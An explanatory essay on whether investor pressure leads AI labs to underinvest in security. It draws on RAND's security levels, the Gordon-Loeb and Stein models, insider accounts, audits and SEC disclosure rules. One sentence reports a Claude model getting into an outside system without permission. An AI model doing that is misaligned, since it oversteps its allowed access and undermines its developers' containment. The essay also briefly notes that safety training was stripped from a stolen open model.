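# Does investor pressure to show AI products lead labs to underinvest in security?

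## What the question asks and how underinvestment is judged

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, usually called AI labs, train large artificial intelligence models and sell access to them. Training is expensive, and labs without a rich parent company pay for much of it with investors' money. Investors can watch a product launch or read a benchmark score, but they see much less of the work that keeps intruders away from the model, because nothing visible happens when it succeeds. Some critics think this leads labs to spend too little on security. Others reply that investors and customers want secure products and pay for them, or that labs fall short for reasons that have little to do with investors.

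Investor pressure here means the effect on a lab's decisions of its need to raise money or keep its valuation when investors judge it by visible progress. A demonstration is anything that shows investors a model's abilities, including a launch, a preview, a benchmark score or a private presentation. Security means protecting a lab's models, secrets, data and systems from intruders and insiders, and keeping models under test inside their test environment.

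### What a lab has to protect

The most concentrated asset is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report on how to protect them from the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

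Labs also keep secret the training methods and design tricks that make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learns the methods can save years of work. These secrets are harder to guard than model weights. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes on servers that a lab can monitor, but a method is also in documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and a researcher can reveal it in a short conversation.

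Leaks of customer data are a more familiar problem. Customers send labs their prompts, documents and source code, and a leak hurts the customers as well as the lab.

RAND's researchers list five places where models are stored or run: the systems that train a model, the research systems where staff modify it, the lab's own internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and outside organisations' machines that run a copy. Even if the weights are secure, a competitor can collect a model's answers through the public service and train another model on them. This technique, called distillation, copies part of the model's ability. Labs also test models in closed environments, which need to keep the models from getting out.

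Security is narrower than AI safety, which also covers how a model behaves towards legitimate users, such as whether it deceives them or helps them build a weapon. Money spent on training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't protect it from theft. But the two subjects overlap when someone steals a model, because the thief could try to remove its safety training. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team and now directs the nonprofit Palisade Research, said in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that his group had done this to Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Security and safety also overlap during testing, because a model that can write and run code may get out of the closed system around it. The lab therefore has to contain its own model, and what it spends on doing so counts as security spending.

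### RAND's five security levels

People in the field mostly use RAND's scale to judge how well a lab protects its model weights. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system can likely stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

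| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack everyone at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | Weights only on servers, compulsory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist organisations, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
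| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in standard operations of a kind they can run more than 100 times a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations to which they give top priority | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Higher security levels require different kinds of sacrifice as well as larger ones. A firm gets much of SL1 by using modern software and a large cloud provider. SL4 requires real sacrifices of productivity and convenience, and its measures include vetting investors and giving the security team enough power to resist other parts of the company. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to repair a critical fault. If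 security does conflict with launch schedules, the conflict will probably be worst at SL4 and SL5.

In 2024, RAND's researchers judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. In 2026, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first set of requirements for reaching it, though building a working data centre that meets them would take further work. The experts had largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A claim that a lab "needs" SL4 or SL5 therefore has less expert agreement behind it than a claim that it needs SL2.

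The scale also measures only protection against the theft or copying of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for research secrets, and point out that a lab might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets. Neither scale grades how well a lab protects customer data or contains models under test. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later proposal by Nevo, the first author of the RAND study, widens the aim to include protection against sabotage and malicious changes to a model.

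### Four links from investors to a shortfall

A lab can have eager investors and weak security without the one causing the other. For investor pressure to be the cause, four things must all be true:

1. Investors judge the lab by demonstrations.
2. Their judgement shifts the lab's money, staff or time.
3. Security loses by the shift.
4. The result falls below a stated yardstick.

Each of these can fail separately. Investors might care more about revenue and customer contracts than about benchmark scores. Managers might hear what investors want and not change what they do. An impressive launch might bring in enough money that the security team grows along with the rest of the lab. Or a lab might trim security that was excessive to begin with, which wouldn't count as underinvestment.

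Time should be assessed separately from spending, because a budget does not show how long engineers have for security work. Suppose a lab doubles its security budget and then brings a launch forward, so that engineers get two weeks for a review that needs six. The accounts would show an increase even though engineers were short of time at the point where mistakes are easiest to make.

One economic reason to expect firms to underinvest in security is that outsiders cannot see it. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a theoretical paper from the Bank of Canada, models firms that protect both themselves and their clients from attack. The clients cannot observe what the firms spend on protection, and in equilibrium the firms spend too little. The model produces this shortfall without any investor pressure, though the argument might also hold with investors in the clients' place.

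### Three yardsticks

Underinvestment means spending less on security than a stated yardstick requires. The yardstick could be the level that would be best for the lab itself, the level that would be best for society, or the level the lab promised. RAND's scale of security levels does not supply a yardstick, because RAND says the scale does not settle which level anybody ought to reach.

A lab's own promise is the easiest standard to check. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most risk management of this kind remains voluntary. If a lab promises to withstand crime syndicates and insiders and then cannot, it has underinvested by its own standard, even if an economist would calculate that it spent enough. But because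 the lab sets this standard, it can make a cautious promise that is easy to keep, or rewrite a demanding one.

For the other two yardsticks the standard tool is a model by two accounting scholars. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. Write z for the spending, L for the loss from a breach, and S(z) for the probability of a breach after the firm has spent z. The firm expects to lose S(z) times L, and it has also paid z, so it picks the z that minimises

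S(z)L + z

More spending always lowers S(z), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. The firm should therefore keep spending until one more dollar saves only one dollar of expected loss, and stop there. (In the original, L also includes the probability that somebody attacks at all. The example below treats an attack as certain.)

Suppose a hypothetical lab that spends z million dollars on security has a breach probability of S(z) = 0.36/(z + 1), which is 36% if it spends nothing. If a breach would cost the lab $100 million, its expected loss plus its security spending, in millions of dollars, is 36/(z + 1) + z. This total is lowest when one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which happens when 36/(z + 1)² = 1. The lab's best spending is therefore $5 million.

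Now suppose the same breach would cost outsiders a further 300. They might be customers whose records leak, or people whom a criminal attacks with the stolen model. Harm that falls on people other than the firm that could have prevented it is called an external cost. The total loss is now 400, and the saving per dollar is 144/(z + 1)². This equals 1 when z + 1 = 12, so the best level for society is 11.

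| Lab spends | Probability of a breach | Lab's expected loss plus spending | Outsiders' expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 36 | 108 | 144 |
| 5 | 6% | 11 | 18 | 29 |
| 11 | 3% | 14 | 9 | 23 |

Going from 5 to 11 leaves the lab worse off by 3 and outsiders better off by 9, so a lab that counts only its own gains and losses will not do it. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls this "rational underinvestment" when it happens across the private sector. Ladish made much the same argument about AI labs in his talk. He thought their existing incentives might get them to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but that SL5 was very unlikely without something more.

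Investors do not cause the gap between 5 and 11, because a lab with one patient owner and no need to raise money would also stop at 5. Evidence that labs spend less than society needs is therefore not by itself evidence that investor pressure is to blame. Much of the argument about AI security conflates the two claims.

Spending of 2 or 3 would be more telling, because the lab would then be falling short by its own standards, and something must explain that. Investor pressure could explain it by leading managers to underestimate L. It could also make security cost more than it appears to. If a month of security work delays a launch and hurts a funding round, the lab loses funding on top of what it spends on wages and equipment. This second case is hard to classify, because if the lost funding is real, low spending may be the lab's best choice given the investors it has. Whether to call it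 underinvestment then depends on whether those investors are right to punish the delay.

### The 37% ceiling and its conditions

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for the kinds of breach probability they analysed, a firm's best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect if it spent nothing extra. The percentage applies to the expected loss, not the full cost of a breach. The hypothetical lab expects to lose 36 if it spends nothing, so its limit is about 13.2, well above its best level of 5.

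They proved this for two families of formula. Let v be the probability of a breach before any new spending, and let α > 0 and β ≥ 1 measure how much protection a dollar buys. The first family is S(z) = v/(αz + 1)^β, which the worked example uses with v = 0.36 and α = β = 1. The second is S(z) = v^(αz + 1), under which very vulnerable information becomes so expensive to protect that a firm may do best to spend nothing on it. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, credits the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov with extending the ceiling to a much wider range of formulas. It also cites Willemson and Hausken, who found cases outside Lelarge's assumptions in which the ceiling fails.

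The proof also requires the firm to be risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome and not about how bad the worst one is. The other requirements are that everything happens in a single period, that protection improves smoothly with each dollar spent, and that new security measures carry no fixed cost.

Several of these assumptions fit AI labs poorly. An isolated network is of little use half built, so much of the spending at SL4 and SL5 probably comes in large lumps, and Gordon and Loeb note that fixed costs raise the optimal total above what their formulas give. They also excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, reasoning that nobody is risk-neutral about a catastrophe, and they add that a risk-averse firm should spend more. RAND's researchers think the theft of future AI models could become a matter of national security. For an AI model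 like that, the 37% figure doesn't cap what society should want a lab to spend. The Gordon-Loeb model also leaves out conflicts of interest between a firm's senior managers and its head of security, and investor pressure would probably affect a lab's security through those conflicts.

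## The case that investor pressure starves security

The simplest version of this view blames careless managers. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner charges that America's leading labs "treat security as an afterthought". A stronger version holds that labs could underinvest even if nobody were careless. In the Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* (September 2026), the AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark described the heads of the AI companies as "well-meaning business leaders who are trapped in this race to the bottom". He was talking about AI development as a whole, but economists have worked out how a similar race could lead companies to underspend on security.

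### How sensible managers get trapped

The standard reply to complaints about short-sighted investors, as *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* puts it, is that a trader who plans to sell next month still gains when a firm modernises its plant, because the share price rises long before the investment pays off. If managers can't fool investors for long, they have no reason to make current results look better at the expense of later ones.

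Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that this reply fails when investors can't see everything that managers do. His model works as follows:

1. A firm's earnings have a lasting part and a random part. Nobody can tell the two apart, so investors treat good earnings today as a sign of good earnings later.
2. Managers can raise today's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's on bad terms. They might cut the customer service that keeps clients loyal, for example. Investors see the earnings but not the borrowing.
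3. Managers care about today's share price, perhaps because they will sell some of their own shares or because the firm must issue new ones.
4. Investors know all this, so they estimate how much borrowing goes on and mark every firm's earnings down by that amount.
5. A manager who stops borrowing reports lower earnings, and investors still mark them down. It therefore pays to go on borrowing.

Investors price the firm correctly, but it still wastes money. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would do better if managers never borrowed from future earnings and investors never marked earnings down, but once investors trusted the figures, managers would gain by inflating them.

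The size of the waste depends on three quantities. Write r for the return that investors require, π for the fraction of their shares that managers sell at today's price, and α₀ for the weight that today's earnings carry in investors' forecasts. In equilibrium, the last dollar of earnings that managers borrow costs the firm this much next year:

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα₀/r)

Suppose r is 10%. If managers sell nothing, π is zero and the cost is $1.10, which is what an efficient firm would accept. If they sell a tenth of their shares and α₀ is one half, the cost rises to $1.83. They will then turn down any hidden investment that returns less than 83%, even though the owners would accept 10%.

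The model applies only to hidden spending, which excludes things investors can easily identify, such as a new factory or a lab's data centres. Investors can't easily see the months that a lab's engineers spend tightening access to model weights, so security is a good candidate for cuts, although Stein doesn't discuss security.

Stein warns that start-ups may escape much of the investor pressure in his model, because their current earnings are a poor guide to a product they haven't yet built. He reports that analysts of young technology firms joke that they don't worry about current earnings until they turn positive. Applying the argument to AI labs therefore means substituting demonstrations for earnings. That seems reasonable if investors treat this year's benchmark scores as a guide to next year's models, but Stein didn't prove this extension. His point about cash applies more easily. A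 firm with few reserves has to keep returning to investors, which acts like a higher π, so an independent lab should face more pressure than one inside a rich parent company.

The model is also hard to test. Stein points out that a firm's share price may rise when it announces an investment even if firms invest too little, because managers who demand an 83% return will announce only excellent projects. Accounts don't reliably reveal underinvestment either, because managers are least likely to cut the items that accounts show clearly.

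He does offer one suggestive case. Analog Devices, a chip maker, invested in small technology firms through a subsidiary, and those firms' losses stayed out of its reported earnings until an accounting rule changed in 1985. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while research inside the company kept growing. A single company proves little, but the timing is consistent with managers watching their reported earnings.

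### Work that investors cannot measure

Stein's managers favor the present over the future. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies people who divide their effort between two tasks when an employer can measure only one. Its first example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Critics of such schemes expect the teacher to drill pupils for the test and neglect their curiosity and writing skills. A factory worker paid per item may likewise wear out the machines.

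If an hour on either task is equally tiring, a worker who cares only about pay and effort will spend no time on the unmeasured task once the employer pays for the measured one, because every hour spent on it loses pay. Under a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the hours as the employer asks, since Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. The builder would hurry at the expense of care, which the homeowner can't measure.

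Aghion and Stein (2008) apply the same idea to whole firms, which must decide whether to show the stock market fast growth or high profit margins. For an AI lab, the measured task would be producing better models and the unmeasured one protecting them. Security is hard to measure, and Anderson and Moore treat metrics as an open challenge in their survey of the economics of information security.

However, Holmstrom and Milgrom were looking for the best contract, and the employer in their model anticipates the problem. An employer who values the unmeasured task will weaken the bonus on the measured one. Investors who wanted secure labs could likewise pay less for demonstrations. The case against investor pressure therefore needs a reason why they don't. One possible reason is that no single investor sets a lab's valuation, so a cautious fund that offers less after an impressive launch may lose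 the deal to a bolder one.

Their other remedy is to split the jobs, with one person doing the measurable work for strong rewards and another doing the rest for a steadier wage. A lab follows this advice when it gives its security team a separate budget and doesn't tie the team's pay to launches. This probably works well for jobs the security team can do alone. It works less well when an upgrade forces the engineers who build the model to change their own tools and habits, as many of the measures at RAND's higher levels would.

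### A launch against an upgrade

A lab that will ask investors for money in three months might have to choose whether a group of engineers finishes a preview of the next model or rebuilds the software staff use to access the model weights. The preview would immediately raise investors' opinion of the lab, while the rebuild would reduce the chance of a theft that might happen in two years or never.

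If the lab postpones the preview, investors may conclude that the model is disappointing. The lab can explain that it is working on security, but a lab with a disappointing model could say the same. This is Stein's trap, applied to launches instead of earnings. Stronger security also requires a greater sacrifice. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that security good enough to stop state attackers would slow a lab's research a lot.

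This could shrink the security budget of the hypothetical lab from the Gordon-Loeb example, whose best choice was to spend $5 million. Suppose its managers give a later breach only a quarter of its real weight, because they expect to have raised their money by then. They then minimise 9/(z + 1) + z instead of 36/(z + 1) + z, where z is again security spending in millions of dollars. The minimum is where 9/(z + 1)² = 1, so they spend $2 million, and the chance of a breach is 12% instead of 6%.

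| Weight that managers give a later breach | Spending ($ million) | Chance of a breach | Lab's true expected loss plus spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 | 6% | 11 |
| One quarter | 2 | 12% | 14 |
| One ninth | 1 | 18% | 19 |
| One thirty-sixth | 0 | 36% | 36 |

The managers save $3 million but add $6 million to the lab's expected losses, so they underinvest in security even when judged only by the lab's own financial interest.

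A weight of one quarter is an assumption, and nobody has measured it at a lab. In Stein's terms, it would describe managers who, before a breach could come to light, sell three quarters of their shares to buyers who can't see the security spending.

The example also suggests why underinvestment could persist. A lab that skimps on security still has an 88% chance of avoiding a breach, and if it does, investors probably won't be able to tell it from a lab that spent the full $5 million. Stein's firms always bear the cost of their borrowing a year later, but a lab that skimps may go a long time without a breach.

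### What finance executives admit to

These are models, and managers might not behave this way. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed financial executives by email and at a November 2003 conference, and interviewed 20 more. The survey had a 10.4% response rate, with answers from 401 firms, and 78% of respondents said they would give up some of their firm's economic value to keep reported earnings smooth.

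In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006), executives said what they would do if they were about to miss an earnings target. 80% would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% would delay a new project even at a small loss of value.

The researchers also described an investment that would return 16% to a firm whose capital cost 12%. The chance of the firm going ahead was 80% if it would still hit analysts' forecast, but fell to 59% if the investment would push earnings ten cents a share below it. One interviewee's firm had enough money for four very valuable projects but took on only two because its finance chief worried about the next few quarters.

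Most of these executives thought they were acting sensibly. Share prices can fall sharply after a small earnings miss, so they thought losing long-term value was less harmful. Stein's managers would give the same defence.

Maintenance is the item in Graham and colleagues' survey that most resembles security, since skipping it saves money now and does damage later. But the researchers didn't ask about security, and executives reported what they believed they would do, which may differ from what they did. The firms were also mostly large and profitable, and 87% of those that stated their ownership were publicly traded. Graham and colleagues found that private firms put more emphasis on cash flow than public ones did, and suggest that stock markets may drive the fixation on earnings. That supports the general idea that investors change what managers watch, but it also means the survey may overstate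 the pressure on a private lab.

The economics of software markets give firms a further reason to hurry, as Ross Anderson explained in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). The first copy of a program is expensive and later copies cost almost nothing, a program becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and users find it costly to switch. One firm therefore tends to win most of the market, and releasing early can matter more than releasing a sound product. Anderson sums up the strategy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and calls it perfectly rational in many such markets.

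Strict security can even drive customers away from a young platform, because it makes work harder for the outside developers the platform needs. A careful firm also can't easily charge more, since buyers have trouble telling good security from bad. Anderson compares them to used-car buyers who can't recognise the good cars and so won't pay what a good one is worth, which leads the owners of good cars to stop selling.

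A firm funded entirely by its founder's savings would have the same reasons to ship early. Investors may add to the hurry if they back only the likely winner, but a rushed release doesn't show whose pressure caused it. Anderson's strategy also suits a lab worse than it suited Microsoft, because a lab can fix a bug in version 3 but can't undo the theft of version 1's weights.

### What people in and near the labs say

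Among the insiders who have complained publicly, Aschenbrenner is the clearest about security against intruders. He had worked at OpenAI, which suffered an intrusion in 2023, and he wrote in an essay that labs were practically handing their most important secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) criticises the assumptions behind the essay's forecast that human-level AI would arrive soon. If Kannegieter is right, labs had more time to improve than Aschenbrenner thought, but Aschenbrenner's description of their security could still be accurate.

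He made this charge about attacks by states in June 2024, when SL5 was still out of reach, so a lab could have failed his test without any pressure from investors. The charge is also too old to show how well labs protect themselves in 2026.

In May 2025, CNBC interviewed more than a dozen AI professionals, including former employees of the companies, who described shrinking schedules and a preference for new products over research and safety checks. Most of what they said was not about security. Former Meta employees said the product group had taken computing power and staff from the research group. OpenAI had released a model that April after some expert testers said its behaviour felt "off", and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

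These complaints are about research and safety testing. James White of the security firm CalypsoAI did tell CNBC that newer models sacrifice security for quality, but he meant that chatbots reject fewer malicious prompts, which is a problem of misuse rather than theft.

The interviews make one link in the argument more believable, because if a tight schedule cuts safety tests short, it could also cut short a security review that needs the same weeks. This is an inference, and the examples from Meta and Google complicate it. Neither company depends on funding rounds to pay for its AI work, so competition and share prices more likely explain the rush there.

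Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in September 2026 that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were dangerously "moving fast and breaking things" in pursuit of market share. That month, according to the Hindustan Times, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic disclosed another case of a Claude model getting into an outside system without permission. Containing a model under test is part of security, so his warning is more relevant than most of the CNBC interviews. But he was describing the companies' general conduct, and a firm can pursue market share to please customers as well as investors.

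Together, the insiders' accounts are good evidence that labs hurry and fairly good evidence that some staff thought security was weak. They provide much less evidence about whether investors are the reason.

### Investors who can look inside

The most serious problem for this view is that Stein assumes investors can't see what managers do, but a lab's largest investors perhaps can. Before putting billions of dollars into a private lab, a fund can ask for a board seat, send in its own security experts and question the lab's head of security. Stein makes a similar point about Japan. He suggests that banks in the same industrial group as a company might know it well, so its managers would have less need to impress outsiders through the share price.

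Some economists welcome investor pressure. Stein cites Michael Jensen's view that it disciplines managers who would otherwise spend the firm's money to suit themselves. Pressure from well-informed investors might lead a lab to cut only the security work that achieves nothing.

But some parts of a lab's security are hard to measure even with access. An outside expert can check whether staff use multifactor login and whether anybody reads the access logs. It is much harder to judge whether a lab could hold off an intelligence agency, and the specialists RAND interviewed disagreed most about the highest security levels. If large investors do inspect labs, the basics are probably in reasonable order and any shortfall is probably at SL4 and SL5.

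An investor who understands a lab's security weaknesses can still profit from an impressive launch by selling to buyers who will pay for it and can't judge security. Executives surveyed by Graham and colleagues saw something like this in public markets. They thought institutions had the most influence over their share price, yet expected those institutions to punish a bad quarter, partly because funds compare their managers with rivals over short periods.

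The objection is therefore strongest for a lab with a few patient backers and no plan to sell shares soon. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI and Anthropic have tentative plans to go public as early as the end of 2026. Once they do, many of their shareholders will be outsiders of the kind Stein had in mind.

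## The case that investors and customers pay for security

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it now has many shareholders who can't inspect its security themselves but have a lot to lose from a theft. The offer price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Much of that value depends on models and methods that rivals don't have. If a thief copies the weights, the lab still has the originals but loses exclusive use of them. Investors should therefore want the lab to protect its weights.

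Reducing the risk of theft is worth a lot to shareholders even if theft is unlikely. If a theft would destroy a tenth of a $1.5 trillion valuation, cutting the chance of one by a percentage point would be worth $1.5 billion to them, and they should be happy for the lab to spend up to that amount to do it.

Research secrets are also at stake. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code, as the Romanian site TechRider reported in *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*. He said he was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding.

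Anthropic repeated the warning in its prospectus, the document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company told investors that governments or its own staff might gain access to its models and other intellectual property, and that spies might take jobs there under false names. Buyers of the shares therefore can't complain that the company hid the risk, but the warning isn't evidence that Anthropic spends enough on prevention, because companies have legal reasons to list anything that could go wrong.

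### What business customers ask for

Customers may push harder for security than investors do. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that businesses and governments tend to be more risk-averse than consumers and so demand more safety and security.

The leading labs depend on such buyers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says most of his company's revenue comes from businesses, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that two customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Customers that large can insist on seeing how the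 lab protects their data.

Most buyers can't send in their own inspectors, so they ask for an outside auditor's work before they sign. Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise the two usual documents:

- **A SOC 2 report** is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, such as who can log in to which system and how staff handle incidents. The auditor always covers security and can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests samples of evidence to see whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.
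- **An ISO 27001 certificate** confirms that a company has a working system for managing security risks. The company assesses its risks, decides which ones to accept, and goes through a standard list of 93 controls, giving a reason for any it leaves out. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks.

A buyer can't learn from either document which attackers the company could stop. The auditors look for evidence that the controls exist and that staff follow them, which is different from hiring experts to break in. The company also chooses which systems the audit covers, so a lab could include the service that handles customers' prompts and leave out the research machines where staff work on its next model. Since the company decides how much risk to accept, it can earn an ISO 27001 certificate while ignoring harm to outsiders.

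A customer's contract may also require the lab to report a breach within a few days, delete prompts after a set time, or pay compensation if data leaks. Suppliers commonly cap that compensation, often at about a year's fees, so the contract makes a breach more expensive for the lab without making it bear the whole loss.

These demands mostly concern the customers' own data. A bank that uses Claude would suffer if its documents leaked, but might not if a foreign state copied Claude's weights. Some of the security the bank pays for also protects the weights, because both depend on the same logins, staff laptops and monitoring teams. But an isolated network for the weights, which RAND requires at SL5, does little to protect the bank's data. Customers have even less influence over the security of a model that a lab keeps for its own use, because it has no buyers.

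### Safety as a selling point

According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI. His argument is about how models behave, but it extends to security if buyers expect a lab that is careful about model behavior to be careful about security too.

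Anthropic makes a similar appeal to investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the company's legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. For the hypothetical lab described earlier, that duty would push spending from $5 million, the best level for the lab, towards $11 million, the best level for society. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so the outsiders whom a stolen model might harm can't.

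In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible to investors and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, its managers expected investors to like a reputation for safety but dislike paying for it. That would fit the argument that investor pressure weakens security better than the argument that it strengthens it.

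He also gives a hint of how customers react. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which he considers slow for the company and attributes partly to a problem with how long it retains data from its Fable model. He mentions that people disliked several Anthropic models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, so nobody can say how many sales Anthropic lost because of the data problem. Still, the problem concerned customers' own data, where their demands should be strongest.

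Anthropic shareholders who wanted more security would have few ways to insist on it. A company that the founders control will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust generally elects the majority of the board. This protects managers equally from investors who want faster launches and investors who want better security. Unhappy shareholders can sell, but they need information about the company's security to do so for the right reasons.

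### What listed companies must disclose

The SEC adopted rules in 2023 that give shareholders some of that information. A listed company that suffers a cyber incident must decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If it is, the company must file a public notice, Form 8-K, within four business days of that decision. According to *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update*, an online guide, the notice must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material effect on the company. The US Attorney General can delay the notice if publishing it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

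The annual report must describe how the company identifies and manages material cyber risks, how the board oversees them, and which managers are responsible and what expertise they have. The company must also disclose whether such risks have materially affected it or probably will. It doesn't have to publish its security budget or name the kinds of attackers it could stop.

As of late November 2026, the rules apply to Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, and to Google DeepMind through its listed parent, Alphabet. They also apply to xAI because its owner, SpaceX, went public in June, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI has no such duty because it is still private, though it expects to be ready to list in 2027. Foreign companies with US listings have parallel duties, as SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), written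 by finance-industry associations, points out.

A theft that would be material for Anthropic might not be for Alphabet, which also has a search engine and an advertising business. The deadline also has no effect on thefts that nobody notices, since a company can't file a Form 8-K about a spy who copied a training method without leaving a trace.

The rules may change. In April 2026, American banking and finance associations asked the SEC to scrap the incident notice and the annual cyber disclosures, arguing that cyber risk doesn't justify special treatment, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026). The SEC is reviewing its non-financial disclosure rules line by line, the law firm A&O Shearman reports in *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026). In September, the SEC proposed abolishing the federal rule that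 lets shareholders put proposals to a company's annual vote, which would remove another way for shareholders to ask about security.

A separate federal rule, likely to take effect in early 2027, will cover companies based on their industry and size, whether or not their shares are listed. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that companies in 16 critical sectors, including information technology, will have to report substantial incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI would probably have to comply. But the reports will go to the government's cybersecurity agency, so they won't help investors compare labs.

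### When buyers can't tell good security from bad

Ross Anderson's comparison of software buyers with used-car buyers draws on the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'". Used-car buyers can't easily tell good cars from bad ones, so they are unwilling to pay extra for quality. The same problem could arise with AI services if customers can't tell which ones are secure.

Suppose businesses would pay $100 for an AI service with strong security and $50 for the same service with weak security. The secure service costs $80 to provide and the weak one $40. If half the providers are secure and customers can't tell which, they will pay at most $75, the average of the two values. Secure providers then lose at least $5 on every sale. Once those providers leave the market or cut their security, customers pay at most $50, although both sides would have gained from a secure service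 sold at $90.

If at least 60% of providers were secure, the average value would be at least $80 and the secure providers could cover their costs. But a lab can save money by cutting its security budget, whereas the owner of a good used car can't save money by turning it into a bad one. A secure provider could switch to weak security, save $40, and keep charging $80 until customers found out. The market could therefore fail even if most labs started out secure.

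Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names help with this problem. Audits help too, because a lab with a SOC 2 report can charge more than one without it, and the higher price can pay for the controls the auditor checks. But two labs with equally good reports look the same to a buyer, even if one could stop a crime syndicate and the other couldn't. Spending beyond the audited standard therefore brings in little extra revenue. If this is right, customers pay for roughly the protection in RAND's SL1 and parts of SL2, and for much less of the protection above that.

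CNAS recommends several ways to make security matter more to buyers, including clearer legal liability, AI insurance and stricter government purchasing. Insurance looks promising because an insurer that has to pay for a breach has more reason than a typical customer to examine the lab closely. A large government buyer could also require SL3 or SL4 in its contracts. Neither would need to rely on the lab's own description of its security.

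### Why investors fund labs that a state could rob

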